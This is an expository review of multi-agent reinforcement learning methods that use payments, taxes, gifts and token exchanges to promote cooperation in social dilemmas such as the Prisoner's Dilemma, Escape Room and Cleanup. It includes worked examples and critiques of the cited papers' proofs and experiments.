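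Agent 1 now applies the chain rule. An extra unit of c would have raised q′ by η, and an extra unit of d would have lowered it by η. Agent 1's extrinsic reward, −2 + 2q′ − p, rises by 2 for every unit of q′, whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 therefore raises c and lowers d, each by 2η times the step size of its incentive function. The reward agent 1 receives from agent 2 does not affect the calculation, because it depends only on agent 1's own move.

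The gap between c and d thus widens by the same amount after every round of learning. It eventually passes 1, after which agent 2 becomes more cooperative at every update until it always cooperates. The same happens with the roles reversed.

Suppose η is 0.01, the gap widens by 0.02 per update, and agent 2 starts out cooperating half the time with no payments on offer. Its cooperation rate first falls, reaching about 25% after 50 updates, when the gap reaches 1. The rate then rises, returning to 50% after about 100 updates and reaching 100% just before the 140th. Like a central planner that looks ahead, agent 1 keeps improving its offer during the first 50 updates, even though agent 2's cooperation is falling.

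The argument also holds for other payoffs, including those in the versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt introduced at the start. Agent 2's cooperation is worth R − S to agent 1 if agent 1 cooperates, and T − P if agent 1 defects. Both differences are positive in those games too, so the gap would keep widening until it exceeded both greed and fear.

The proof's relevance to practice depends on its assumptions. It assumes that agents have exact gradients instead of estimates from noisy play, and that they are not charged for the incentives they give. It also puts no limit on the payments. In the example, by the time agent 2 always cooperates, c has reached about 1.4 and d has fallen to about −1.4, which amounts to a fine, and both are still changing. The proof therefore shows that the incentives become large enough to work, but not that they stay small or ever settle.

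A less obvious assumption is that each agent adjusts its probability of cooperating directly, so an update has the same effect when that probability is 1% as when it is 50%. In a policy network, as with the central planner's players, updates have less effect as the probability approaches zero, so good incentives may come too late to change an agent's behavior. Yang and colleagues reduce this risk in their experiments by having agents choose some moves at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all moves are random at first, and the random share falls to 1% over 5,000 episodes.

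### From the proof to neural networks

The experimental version of the Prisoner's Dilemma drops several of these simplifications. The agents remember the previous round, use small neural networks and estimate their gradients from play. They trained for 60,000 episodes of five rounds each. Over 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to a joint reward of −2 per round, the total under mutual cooperation. Payments between the agents cancel out in this total.

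LOLA does about as well in this game. With estimated gradients, its agents averaged −1.17 each, or about −2.3 together. Yang and colleagues took this result from the LOLA paper instead of rerunning the method. So the Prisoner's Dilemma gives no reason to prefer payments to shaping the other agent's learning through moves. The experiment confirms that the proof's conclusion holds when learning is noisy, though agents still weren't charged for the payments they made.

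Altmann and colleagues later ran LIO on the same payoffs and also found high cooperation, although it broke down when they rescaled the rewards. Both agents have to be able to pay. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with a naive learner, the naive learner cooperated and the LIO agent defected.

### Escape Room

Escape Room gives an agent a much stronger motive to pay. An agent that goes to the door loses 1 if nobody is at the lever and earns 10 if enough others are. With two agents, the one at the door is therefore better off by 11 if the other goes to the lever, and a payment of just over 1 is enough to get the other to go.

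Paying is harder to learn when there are three agents and two are needed at the lever, because one agent there achieves nothing alone. Paying one agent to go to the lever is worth about 3.7 on average if the other goes a third of the time, as it would by choosing at random, and nothing if the other never goes.

LIO solved both versions. Over 20 runs, the agents' total reward, in which payments again cancel out, came close to the maximum of 9 with two agents and 8 with three. Although the agents initially differed only in their random parameters, one learned to leave by the door and the rest learned to pull the lever. A version of LIO in which the agents had to estimate one another's policies also succeeded, but learned more slowly.

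The other methods did worse:

- **No payments.** Ordinary policy-gradient agents either stayed where they were or ran for the door, and their total was negative.
- **Payments as actions.** Yang and colleagues gave policy-gradient agents a give-reward action, in one version with a fixed amount and in another with any amount up to 2. These agents sometimes solved the game, but the results varied widely from run to run.
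- **LOLA with payments.** LOLA agents with the same give-reward actions also succeeded only some of the time.

The comparison with give-reward actions is the most informative, because those agents could also pay one another but could not trace how a payment affects the recipient's learning. Yang and colleagues see those agents' failures as strong evidence that conventional reinforcement learning is a poor way to learn to pay. The evidence is good, but the methods also account for payments differently, which may explain some of LIO's advantage. An agent with a give-reward action has what it gives deducted from the reward that trains its policy, while a LIO agent's policy is trained without that deduction.

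To see what the agents had learned to reward, Yang and colleagues sorted them by their final behaviour into "Cooperators", which preferred the lever, and "Winners", which preferred the door, and examined the incentives each type had received during training. Cooperators had received incentives for going to the lever and almost none for other moves. The incentives that Winners received eventually faded away, because a Cooperator gains nothing from rewarding a Winner.

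The agents took time to settle into roles. A conference reviewer of the paper by Yang and colleagues noticed that, in the three-agent game, Winners had received about as much for going to the lever as Cooperators had. That makes sense early in training, when no agent has settled on the door and any of them might be worth paying to pull the lever.

Another reviewer regretted that no experiment had more than three agents. The published paper includes a run of Escape Room with five agents and three needed at the lever, where LIO also reached the maximum of 20 − 3 = 17. But this case favours self-interested payment, because an agent at the door earns 10, which is more than enough to pay all three lever-pullers itself.

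### Cleanup

Cleanup is a harder test because the agents have to learn from images, and cooperating takes many steps. Yang and colleagues trained two agents on a seven-by-seven map and on a ten-by-ten map. On the larger map, apples grow back more slowly and stop growing at a lower level of waste. Each episode lasted 50 steps, and each method was run five times. LIO agents learned by actor-critic, a form of policy gradient in which a second network estimates future reward.

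The incentive function received both the image and a signal showing which agents had just fired their cleaning beam, so it did not have to detect this from the image alone. It still had to learn that cleaning was worth rewarding and that firing the beam does not always remove waste.

On both maps, LIO agents earned significantly more extrinsic reward than the self-interested alternatives, without subtracting the incentives they paid. They earned nearly as much as a pair trained centrally on the two agents' joint reward, which served as an approximate upper limit. One LIO agent specialised in cleaning the river, while the other picked almost all the apples and paid the cleaner.

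Actor-critic agents, with or without give-reward actions, also learned to clean, but then both rushed for the apples. Inequity-averse agents, whose reward falls when they earn more than the others, shared the work somewhat better. In recordings that Yang and colleagues posted online under the title *Learning to Incentive Other Learning Agents*, these agents cooperate to some extent but don't settle into the roles of cleaner and harvester.

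Around episode 30,000 on the small map, a LIO agent that had been reliably cleaning stopped doing so for a while. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the agents' continued exploration, which may lead to one of them being paid for the wrong action and changing its behaviour.

#### What the harvester learned to reward, and what it forgot

Yang and colleagues also examined the harvester's incentive function on its own. At intervals during training on the small map, they paired the harvester with three scripted partners. One moved around in the river without cleaning, another cleaned successfully, and the third fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste.

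At episodes 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000, the harvester paid the successful cleaner significantly more than the one that missed. It had learned to reward successful cleaning and not just the attempt, which explains how its real partner became a competent cleaner. After episode 40,000, it began to pay for misses as well.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the harvester may have "forgotten" the difference because its real partner had stopped missing by then. This is plausible because an agent learns what to pay for an action by tracing how a payment changed the recipient's update, and that update includes only actions the recipient took. Once nobody misses, the harvester gets no more evidence about what to pay for a miss, while the network that sets its payments keeps changing for other reasons.

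The lapse did no harm as long as the partner kept cleaning properly. A new partner, or an old one whose behavior had changed, could have collected payment for firing at nothing. Yang and colleagues point out that incentives in Escape Room stayed correct, and they attribute this to the higher rate of random moves there. Agents kept choosing at random at least 10% of the time in the two-agent version of Escape Room and 30% in the three-agent version, compared with 5% in Cleanup. More random moves can remedy the problem, but those moves are often bad.

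#### Did the agents need the payments?

LIO agents clearly divided the work and paid for it, but it is less clear whether they needed payments to do so. In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the reduced Cleanup game to test a different method, in which agents learn to take on a share of one another's rewards. They also trained plain actor-critic agents without any payments, using default settings that they had not tuned for the game. These agents came close to the maximum, contrary to what Yang and colleagues had found.

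Gemp and colleagues conclude that the reduced game does not distinguish between the methods. They note that its apples grow back quickly and its agents cannot turn around. With only two agents and plenty of apples, cleaning may be worthwhile without payments, because the cleaner can expect to pick a good part of what it makes grow. They did not run LIO, which needs access to the other agents' policies, so the two sets of results come from different code. Still, if an ordinary learner can do well with one implementation and badly with another, its failure is weak evidence that the game requires payments. Escape Room is a better test, since an agent there can only lose reward by going to the lever unless another agent pays it.

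Dong and colleagues ran LIO in Cleanup with more agents. Over five runs with three agents, it learned to cooperate within two million steps. It was less effective with five and ten agents. They attribute this to what they call a second-order social dilemma, in which everyone benefits when somebody pays the cleaners, so each agent would rather leave the paying to others.

The ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma from the planner experiments shows how this can happen. A player that cooperates there loses 1 point and gives each of the others only a third of a point, so no player would gain by covering that loss alone. At least four of the others would have to share the payment for each to gain, and a player that pays nothing while four others pay gets the same third of a point.

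## Central planners that do not model how the players learn

A central planner has no reason to let others do the paying, so it avoids the free-riding that may have weakened LIO in larger groups. But MetaGrad, like LIO, traces the effect of each payment through the recipient's next update, so it needs a model of how every recipient learns. A planner could instead change the payoffs so that each player earns the most by cooperating, and let the players learn this by any method.

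In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, any bonus above 1 makes cooperation dominant, so a bonus of 1.2 should work on any competent learner that cares only about its own reward. The same bonus keeps working when a new player joins or an old one switches to a different learning algorithm. In contrast, a planner that had fitted its payments to the old player's updates might have to start again.

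This matters most when the planner can't choose the players. In *IQ-Flow*, Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure argue that nobody can guarantee the type, number or tasks of the agents in an open environment. They want to change the reward system so that rational agents stay in a cooperative equilibrium.

Giving every agent the group's average reward would also remove the conflict of interest. Guresti and colleagues reject this as suboptimal, as do Yang and colleagues, who give the example of an economy that shares all income equally and so produces little. Each agent would also have trouble telling what its own actions achieved, since most of its reward would depend on the others.

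### How IQ-Flow decides what to reward

IQ-Flow (Incentive Q-Flow) estimates action values from the agents' stored experience, without being given the payoffs in advance. An action value Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following a particular policy. IQ-Flow estimates three such values for each agent. The selfish value counts the agent's own extrinsic reward, the incentivised value adds the incentives currently on offer, and the collective value counts everyone's extrinsic rewards.

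For one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the values of cooperating and defecting are:

| Other player's move | Selfish value (C / D) | Collective value (C / D) | Incentivised value with a bonus of 1.2 (C / D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 / 4 | 6 / 4 | 4.2 / 4 |
| Defects | 0 / 1 | 4 / 2 | 1.2 / 1 |

Without the bonus, defecting is always best for the individual and cooperating is always best for the group. The bonus raises R above T and S above P, so cooperating becomes best for the individual too, and neither greed nor fear remains a reason to defect.

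Estimating these values is difficult because the planner cannot order agents to try cooperating, so it has to judge good behaviour from records of agents that mostly behaved selfishly. IQ-Flow uses implicit Q-learning, a form of offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored experience without choosing the actions. When it estimates a state's value, it penalises guesses that are too low more heavily than those that are too high. Suppose the records contain two actions equally often, one worth 1 and the other worth 4. An ordinary average gives 2.5. If low guesses count nine times as much as high ones, the estimate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, close to the value of the better action.

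A few examples of good behaviour may therefore be enough, but there must be some. If no agent ever went to the lever in Escape Room, the records could not show the value of going there. Agents in the experiments explored at random, and in the ten-agent Escape Room the exploration rate was still 0.5 at the end of its schedule.

IQ-Flow then goes through stored situations and compares an agent's best action by incentivised value with its best action by collective value, holding the other agents' actions as they were. Where the two differ, it treats the cooperative action as the correct answer in a classification problem. It turns the incentivised values into probabilities and computes the loss

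−log [ e^Q(C) / (e^Q(C) + e^Q(D)) ]

Against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Q(C) is 3 and Q(D) is 4 before any incentives, so cooperation has a probability of 27% and the loss is 1.31. Paying more for cooperating reduces the loss. The loss term no longer applies once cooperating becomes the better choice, so it does not keep pushing payments up as the gradients in the LIO proof do.

To calculate how a change in the incentives would affect the incentivised values, IQ-Flow makes 20 trial updates to its own estimates on one batch of experience. It then measures the loss on a second batch and backpropagates it through those updates. Because IQ-Flow differentiates through its own learning rather than the agents', it needs no access to their parameters or learning rules, though it does need their observations, actions and extrinsic rewards.

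Guresti and colleagues add two penalty terms that limit the size of the incentivised values. The first applies where the selfish action is already cooperative, to discourage needless payment. The second applies everywhere else, because large incentives for the wrong behaviour can do damage early in training.

Because IQ-Flow considers one agent at a time, it tries to make cooperating with a defector the better choice only if doing so helps the group. It does help in all three matrix games introduced at the start. But if the temptation payoff T in Stag Hunt, with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 1, were 1.5 instead of 3, one cooperator and one defector would earn 1.5 between them, less than the 2 that two defectors earn. The game would still be a social dilemma, but defecting against a defector would be better for the group, so IQ-Flow would not try to draw a pair out of mutual defection.

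### IQ-Flow in the test games

Guresti and colleagues first ran IQ-Flow on those three matrix games, each repeated for 20 rounds, with incentives between 0 and 2. They did no tuning and left out the cost terms. They inspected the payoffs at five points between episodes 30 and 750. By the end, R was above T and S was above P in all three games, in both the single-round payoffs and the estimated long-run values. The test was an illustration, and they did not compare IQ-Flow with another method or report how often the agents cooperated.

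In Escape Room, IQ-Flow reached the maximum with both five agents (28) and ten (45), without subtracting incentives, while agents without incentives did poorly. In the ten-agent game, MetaGrad as Guresti and colleagues implemented it did about as badly as no incentives, and they say they could not replicate the optimum that Yang and colleagues reported. The size of IQ-Flow's lead there is therefore little evidence that it is the better method, although it also learned faster than MetaGrad had in the original results. Removing the cost terms made no clear difference in Escape Room.

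In Cleanup, with two agents on a seven-by-seven map, IQ-Flow matched the upper limit, which was set by two agents trained on their shared reward. MetaGrad came close, and ordinary actor-critic agents did poorly. The cost terms did matter here, as IQ-Flow learned best with both and worse when the researchers removed the first or both.

Both planners paid the cleaner similar amounts, but MetaGrad also paid the harvester, which needed no incentive to pick apples, while IQ-Flow learned not to. Guresti and colleagues attribute this to IQ-Flow's ability to tell where a dilemma exists. That seems right, since its loss and first cost term both depend on that distinction, while MetaGrad discourages waste only by penalizing payments in general.

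In Cleanup, IQ-Flow's performance varied widely towards the end of training because it sometimes dropped when the agents' policies became "too disconnected from the mechanism". The researchers therefore replaced the agents with untrained ones every 1,000 episodes. They measured performance every 500 episodes to filter out the temporary losses while the new agents learned.

That is awkward for a method meant to suit any competent learner. If the incentives had made cooperation the best choice in every situation, trained agents should have kept cooperating without a reset. The planner's estimates may have been reliable only for the kinds of behaviour in its recent data. If so, the planner still depended on what the agents did, even though it ignored how they learned. However, successive groups of untrained agents learned to cooperate under the same planner, and new agents learned faster with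 a frozen copy of a trained IQ-Flow mechanism than with a shared reward. Gemp and colleagues' doubts about this small version of Cleanup also apply here, so a good score on it is only modest evidence for any incentive method.

### Charging agents for the harm they do

IQ-Flow looks for incentives just large enough to change an agent's choice. An older idea from economics sets the incentive according to an action's effect on other people. Economists call this effect an externality if the person who causes it neither pays nor gets paid for it, as when a factory pollutes a river that others use. A Pigovian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges people for the harm they do to others, and the same principle supports an allowance for people whose actions benefit others.

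In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, defecting lowers the other player's payoff by 3, from 3 to 0 if that player cooperates and from 4 to 1 if it defects. With a tax of 3 on defection, a player facing a cooperator gets 4 − 3 = 1 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, it gets 1 − 3 = −2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The tax therefore makes cooperation dominant, by a margin of 2 in both cases.

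Any tax above 1 would also have worked, but a tax equal to the harm spares the planner from working out how tempting defection is or how the agent learns. An agent that pays for all the harm it does gains from an action only what the group gains. The margin of 2 therefore equals the rise in the players' total when one of them switches to cooperating. Baumann and colleagues considered paying each player the sum of what the others earn, which creates the same margin, but the planner has to keep paying while both players cooperate, whereas cooperators never pay the tax.

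The difficulty is knowing how much harm an action does. In Chicken, defecting lowers the other player's payoff by 2 if that player cooperates (from 3 to 1), but by 4 if that player also defects (from 4 to 0). *Curb Your Enthusiasm for Pigovian Taxes*, a law review article, argues that a uniform rate for real taxes is easy to design if each additional act does the same harm, but may allocate resources badly if the harm varies a lot. In Cleanup, the harm from staying in the orchard depends on how dirty the river is and who else is cleaning it, so no single rate would be right throughout an episode.

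A planner can sometimes learn a good tax without observing how players learn. *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Cui, Fazel and Du, 2024) studies games such as choosing a route through traffic, where each additional driver slows down the others. The planner sets a tax and observes only the resulting equilibrium. It therefore doesn't need a model of how drivers adjust, but it can learn from a tax only after they have settled into equilibrium.

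### A planner that learns tax rates

Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal "Pigovian Tax" in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, brought the idea to learning agents, and they published a revised version as *LOPT* (2025). Their planner observes the whole environment, together with every agent's action and reward. It sets a tax rate θᵢ on each agent's reward rᵢ and a share δᵢ of the proceeds that the agent receives as an allowance. Agent i's reward therefore changes by

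Fᵢ = −θᵢrᵢ + δᵢ Σⱼ θⱼrⱼ

In the two-agent Escape Room, suppose the planner taxes only the agent at the door, at 20%, and gives all the proceeds to the agent at the lever. The first agent keeps 8 of its reward of 10, and the second ends up with −1 + 2 = 1. The second agent now gets more reward by going to the lever than by staying put, and the total reward is still 9. The planner can also save tax revenue in a "bank" and decide how much of it to spend on allowances later.

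The planner learns by ordinary policy gradient, and its reward is the group's total reward. It tries different tax and allowance rates and becomes more likely to choose those that were followed by high totals. The agents learn at the same time from their after-tax rewards, and the planner never calculates how a tax changes the agents' learning updates.

Hua and colleagues justify the method by defining an ideal tax, but the definition has the wrong sign. It starts from the joint action a* that is best for the group and measures how much long-run welfare, Q, falls if agent i does something else while the others keep to their part, a*₋ᵢ:

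Eᵢ = Q*(s, a*) − Q(s, a*₋ᵢ, aᵢ)

The paper then adds this amount to the agent's reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, welfare is 6 if both players cooperate and 4 if one defects. As printed, the formula would therefore reward deviation, because a defector would receive a bonus of 2 on top of its reward of 4, while a cooperator would receive nothing extra.

Hua and colleagues clearly intend the opposite. They describe a tax on harmful behaviour, and one of their proofs requires an agent to end up with less by deviating than by cooperating. Since deviating yields more before tax, the added term has to be negative. With the sign reversed, the defector gets 4 − 2 = 2, less than the cooperator's 3.

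Even then, the formula gives a smaller charge than a true Pigovian tax, which would equal the full harm to the other player. The welfare loss of 2 is that harm, 3, minus the defector's own gain of 1. Deducting the gain can make the charge too small to make cooperating the better choice. In Chicken, a player that defects against a cooperator gains 1 and lowers the other player's payoff by 2, so welfare falls by 1. A charge of 1 would leave the defector with 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. A charge of 2, the full harm, would leave it with 2, so it would do better to cooperate.

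These problems affect the theory more than the trained planner, which learns its rates from the group's total reward and does not use the formula.

### What the two theorems assume

According to the first theorem, some combination of tax and allowance rates can always reproduce the ideal tax for a given agent at a given moment, if the other agents' actions count as part of the environment. The required tax rate is the externality divided by the agent's reward, so the planner can only tax an agent when it earns a reward. An agent that idles in the orchard while the river fills with waste may earn nothing at that moment, so the planner has to wait and tax the apples it picks later.

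According to the second theorem, a tax policy that maximises social welfare is "qualitatively equivalent" to the ideal tax, meaning that it makes harmful deviations unprofitable. The proof is by contradiction. If an agent could still gain from a harmful action, the agent would take it, and a different tax policy would produce higher welfare. The theorem ignores the influence that other agents have through their interactions.

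That condition removes much of what makes social dilemmas hard. The proof considers only whether one agent would deviate while all the others do what is best for the group, so it covers greed but not fear. In Stag Hunt, where fear is the only motive for defecting, a tax of zero meets the condition, yet two players that begin by defecting would keep defecting. In Cleanup, an agent's best choice also depends on whether others are already cleaning, which changes as they learn. The second theorem also assumes that the tax policy is already optimal and does not show that reinforcement learning will find such a policy, so the case for LOPT depends on its experiments.

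### LOPT in Escape Room and Cleanup

Hua and colleagues tested LOPT on Escape Room with two agents, where one must be at the lever, and with three agents, where two must be. LOPT quickly reached the maximum total reward in both. The paper gives these maxima as 8 and 9, respectively, but by its rules they are 9 and 8. The agents learned to finish in one step, with the required number at the lever and the rest at the door. The planner taxed agents that left by the door and paid allowances to those at the lever.

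LIO came close to the maximum, but its agents sometimes went back to selfish behaviour during training. Agents with a give-reward action produced variable and generally worse results, and policy-gradient agents without payments failed completely. LOPT's success is surprising because the standard reinforcement learning planner that Yang and colleagues tested in Escape Room had nearly always failed.

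Hua and colleagues let the agents turn around in two-agent Cleanup, which the LIO experiments had not allowed. LOPT came close to the best possible total on both the seven-by-seven and ten-by-ten maps, while LIO failed to learn an efficient policy on either. But most of the other methods also came close on the smaller map, including plain actor-critic and PPO agents that received no payments. This agrees with what Gemp and colleagues found, and it means that LOPT's score on the smaller map is not evidence that the agents needed a tax.

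The methods' results differ more on the ten-by-ten map. Inequity-averse agents and agents that could give rewards of any size did much worse there, while the performance of plain actor-critic and PPO agents dropped less. When the researchers fixed the agents' direction again, as in the original LIO experiments, LOPT remained stable but LIO did not.

The most demanding test had five agents on an 18-by-25 map. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps instead of 50, and apples grew back less readily, with a regrowth setting of 0.05 compared with 0.5 on the smallest map. LOPT outperformed plain PPO and two methods in which agents generate extra rewards for themselves. One has agents reason about how their actions influence others, and the other rewards curiosity. None of the three transfers reward between agents. Hua and colleagues did not compare LOPT with MetaGrad or IQ-Flow in any game, so their results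 favour taxes and allowances over no transfers but do not show which central planner works best.

In one recorded episode of the five-agent game, three agents began by cleaning. One became a full-time cleaner and two split their time between cleaning and picking apples, while the remaining two agents only harvested. The harvesters paid heavy taxes, the part-timers received allowances when they cleaned and paid tax when they harvested, and the cleaner received large allowances. The ideal tax, even with its sign corrected, could not have produced those allowances. It compares each agent's action with the best joint action, and no departure from the best joint action can raise welfare, so an agent could at most avoid paying tax.

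## Agents that give rewards as ordinary actions or by fixed exchange rules

A planner such as LOPT observes every agent and can tax them all. Agents can also pay one another directly, without a planner and without LIO's calculation of how a payment alters the recipient's next update. This is practical because an agent can rarely read another agent's parameters or find out how it learns. The agents can either learn when to give, just as they learn when to move, or follow an exchange rule that their designers have fixed.

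### Gifts as ordinary actions

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added a give-reward action to Harvest. Each of ten agents could fire a gifting beam, which split a reward of 1 equally among the agents within range. They could also fire a tagging beam, which took its target out of the game for 25 steps. Each agent learned with a deep Q-network, a standard method in which a neural network estimates action values, and could not tell the others apart. The researchers tried three ways of funding the gifts:

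- **Zero-sum.** The giver loses as much as it gives.
- **Fixed budget.** Each agent starts an episode with 40 points that it can only give away.
- **Replenishing budget.** An agent starts with nothing to give and gains 1 point of budget for every two apples it picks.

Without gifts, the agents learned to overharvest. Their rewards collapsed between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500, then recovered as they learned to tag one another often enough for the apples to grow back. Agents with either kind of budget went through the same collapse. Zero-sum givers had only a brief dip and reached their best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

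Gifts helped only when the giver lost reward by giving them. Lupu and Precup explain this mainly by how the agents learned to tag each other. Early in training, agents choose many actions at random, and under the zero-sum rule an agent loses 1 point each time it randomly gives a gift with another agent in range. It can avoid the loss by tagging the others first, so these agents learned to aim the tagging beam before overharvesting made it useful. They later fired it far less often than agents trained under other conditions, but hit more often.

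The gifts may also have encouraged restraint. When the researchers disabled both beams in saved copies of the agents, zero-sum givers from episodes 1,500 to 3,000 harvested more sustainably than the others. The effect did not last, and all the agents eventually became greedy when they could not tag one another.

Gifting rates fell towards zero in all three versions, since each agent does better by accepting gifts and giving none. Lupu and Precup compare this with reciprocal altruism in animals, which requires a way to recognise cheats that accept help and never return it. The agents in their experiments all looked alike, and Lupu and Precup doubt that learning a separate gifting policy for every other agent would scale. Gifting did no better in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Phan, Sommer and colleagues found in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange in Multi-Agent Reinforcement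 Learning* that agents ended in mutual defection whether gifts were zero-sum or came from a replenishing budget.

### Why gifts can help in Stag Hunt

Gifts that die out could still be useful if the agents need them only while learning. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) tested this in Stag Hunt. Two agents get 2 each if they hunt together, and an agent that forages always gets 1. An agent that hunts alone loses 2, 6 or 10, depending on the version. Hunting is therefore better only if the partner hunts more than 75%, 87.5% or about 92% of the time, respectively, so agents that start out undecided tend to learn to forage.

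Wang and colleagues let each agent give the other 10 points of its own reward along with its move, and trained 1,024 pairs of deep Q-networks on each version:

| Reward for hunting alone | Pairs that learned to hunt together, no gifts | Pairs that learned to hunt together, gifts |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped most where hunting alone was most dangerous, though about four in five pairs still failed to hunt together. Wang and colleagues explain that a gift lowers the partner's risk by reducing the loss from hunting alone. They also used exact gradients to calculate that gifts widen the range of starting policies that lead to hunting together.

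Offsetting the loss from hunting alone cannot be the whole explanation, because in a single round the partner receives the gift whether it hunts or forages. If hunting alone gives a payoff of −6, a gift of 10 raises it to 4, but the gift also raises a forager's payoff from 1 to 11, so foraging is still better by 7.

The giver's own loss may matter more. Suppose each agent hunts without giving 40% of the time, forages without giving 10% of the time, and splits the rest equally between hunting with a gift and foraging with one. Ignoring gifts received, hunting without giving is worth −0.8 and foraging without giving is worth 1. The average over all four actions is −5.2, because the agent gives half the time and loses 10 each time it does. Both non-giving actions are therefore much better than average, so a policy-gradient update strengthens both, but it strengthens hunting almost three times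 as much because the agent already hunts more often. Without gifts, an agent with the same four-to-one preference for hunting would shift towards foraging. In the gradient calculation, the giver's loss can therefore help by reinforcing the agents' existing preference for hunting.

Wang and colleagues prove that in any one-shot game, a player always does better by not giving, and that adding zero-sum gifts leaves the game's pure-strategy equilibria unchanged. Stag Hunt already has a good equilibrium, which learners can still reach. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma's only equilibrium is mutual defection, so zero-sum gifts cannot resolve it.

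In a repeated game, an agent can make its gifts depend on what its partner did last. In a ten-round version of the Stag Hunt where an agent that hunts alone loses 6, 19.7% of pairs learned to hunt together with gifts, compared with none without them.

### Giving more to agents that help

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) present a method called LASE in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*. Each agent gives away shares of its own extrinsic reward. A formula sets the size of each share, and agents whose actions helped the giver more than it expected get larger shares.

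To find agent j's share, agent i compares the value Q of what everyone actually did with the value it would have expected given its prediction of j's behaviour:

share = [Q(actual actions) − Σ π̂(a′) Q(j does a′ instead)] / [(N − 1)(max Q − min Q)]

Here π̂(a′) is the predicted probability that j takes action a′, and N is the number of agents. The maximum and minimum are taken over j's possible actions, with the other agents' actions held fixed. If the result is negative, j gets nothing.

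For example, agents i and j both cooperate in one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, but agent i had predicted only a 25% chance that j would. Agent i gets 3 points, compared with an expected 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.75. It gives away (3 − 0.75)/3 = 75% of its points, or 2.25.

To predict j's actions, agent i converts its own view into an estimate of what j sees and feeds that estimate to a second policy network. Agent i trains this network on its own experience but does not use it to choose its own moves. It must observe j's actions but does not need access to j's parameters or learning rule. Unlike LIO, which models how other agents learn, this method models what they do.

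LASE agents cooperated about 93% of the time in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The formula may explain why they didn't always cooperate. With two agents and accurate predictions, a cooperator's share equals the probability that it would have defected, so an agent that always cooperates receives no gifts.

In a four-agent version of Cleanup, one LASE agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing from the game itself, but the other three gave it part of their rewards. Agents trained to maximise the group's total reward earned more in total, but their rewards were less equal, scoring 0.496 on an equality index with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.802 for LASE. A LASE agent paired with scripted partners also gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that only went for apples.

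Kong and colleagues also tried a version that assumed other agents acted at random, rather than predicting what they would do. It cooperated only slightly less well but gave away more, 46% instead of 35% in Cleanup. The predictions therefore mainly kept the agents from giving more than they needed to.

In LASE, the agent learns how to play, but a formula determines what it gives. The agent therefore cannot learn to stop giving, which avoids the decline that Lupu and Precup observed. Exchange rules also determine giving by formula, but without predicting other agents' behaviour.

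### Thanking other agents with tokens

Phan and colleagues proposed Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), in which neighbouring agents exchange tokens that raise or lower their rewards. After each step, an agent checks whether its reward plus the value of its new situation is at least as high as it expected. If so, it sends a token worth x to every neighbour. Each neighbour makes the same check for its own step, with the token added to its reward, and replies with +x if the check passes and −x if it fails. Each agent then adds the largest token and the lowest reply it received to its own reward.

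*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann et al., 2026) works out how this changes the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators thank each other and accept each other's thanks, so each gets R + 2x. A defector that exploits a cooperator sends a token and gets a rejection, which leaves it with T − x, while the cooperator keeps the token and gets S + x. Two defectors exchange nothing and get P each.

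Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if R + 2x ≥ T − x, which means x ≥ (T − R)/3. Against a defector, it is at least as good if S + x ≥ P, which means x ≥ P − S. The token must therefore satisfy

x ≥ max{P − S, (T − R)/3}

Greed is weighted a third as much as fear because a cooperator gains two tokens where a defector would lose one, a difference of three. With payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, the token must be worth at least max{1, 1/3} = 1, and more than 1 for cooperating to be strictly better.

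This calculation assumes that cooperators send tokens when they cooperate with each other and that defectors send none when both defect. But the rule only compares results with expectations, and once agents have come to expect mutual defection, it no longer falls short. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome depended on how agents formed their expectations. MATE cooperated about as well as LIO and LOLA when agents took the value of their new situation into account, but ended in mutual defection when they only compared each reward with their past average.

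The condition also sets no upper limit on token size, but a token can be too large. In four-agent Coin, a token of 1 worked best. With larger tokens, one agent often "bribed" the others to move away, then collected the coins itself. In Harvest, with tokens above 2, neighbours gained more by thanking each other for doing nothing than by picking apples.

### Agreeing on a token

*MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) found that agents' tokens need to be equal in size as well as suitably sized. In two-agent Coin, cooperation was highest when both agents used a token of 1 or both used 2, and lower when one used 1 and the other used 2.

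MEDIATE starts every agent with a token of 0.1. After each round of training, an agent changes its token in proportion to the relative change in its estimates of future reward, scaled by the size of the lowest reward it has encountered. The agents then agree on the average of their tokens without revealing them. An agent whose token is 0.8 might split it into 0.5, −0.9 and 1.2, keep one part and send the others to two neighbours, who do the same with theirs. Each agent announces the sum of the parts it holds, and the total of those sums divided by the number of agents gives the average.

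In one version, agents start their next adjustment from the agreed token. In another, each agent keeps adjusting its own token and uses the agreed value only for exchanges. In a two-agent Coin game with scaled-down rewards, 97% of the coins that agents collected with the second version were their own colour, compared with 69% for MATE with a fixed token of 1.

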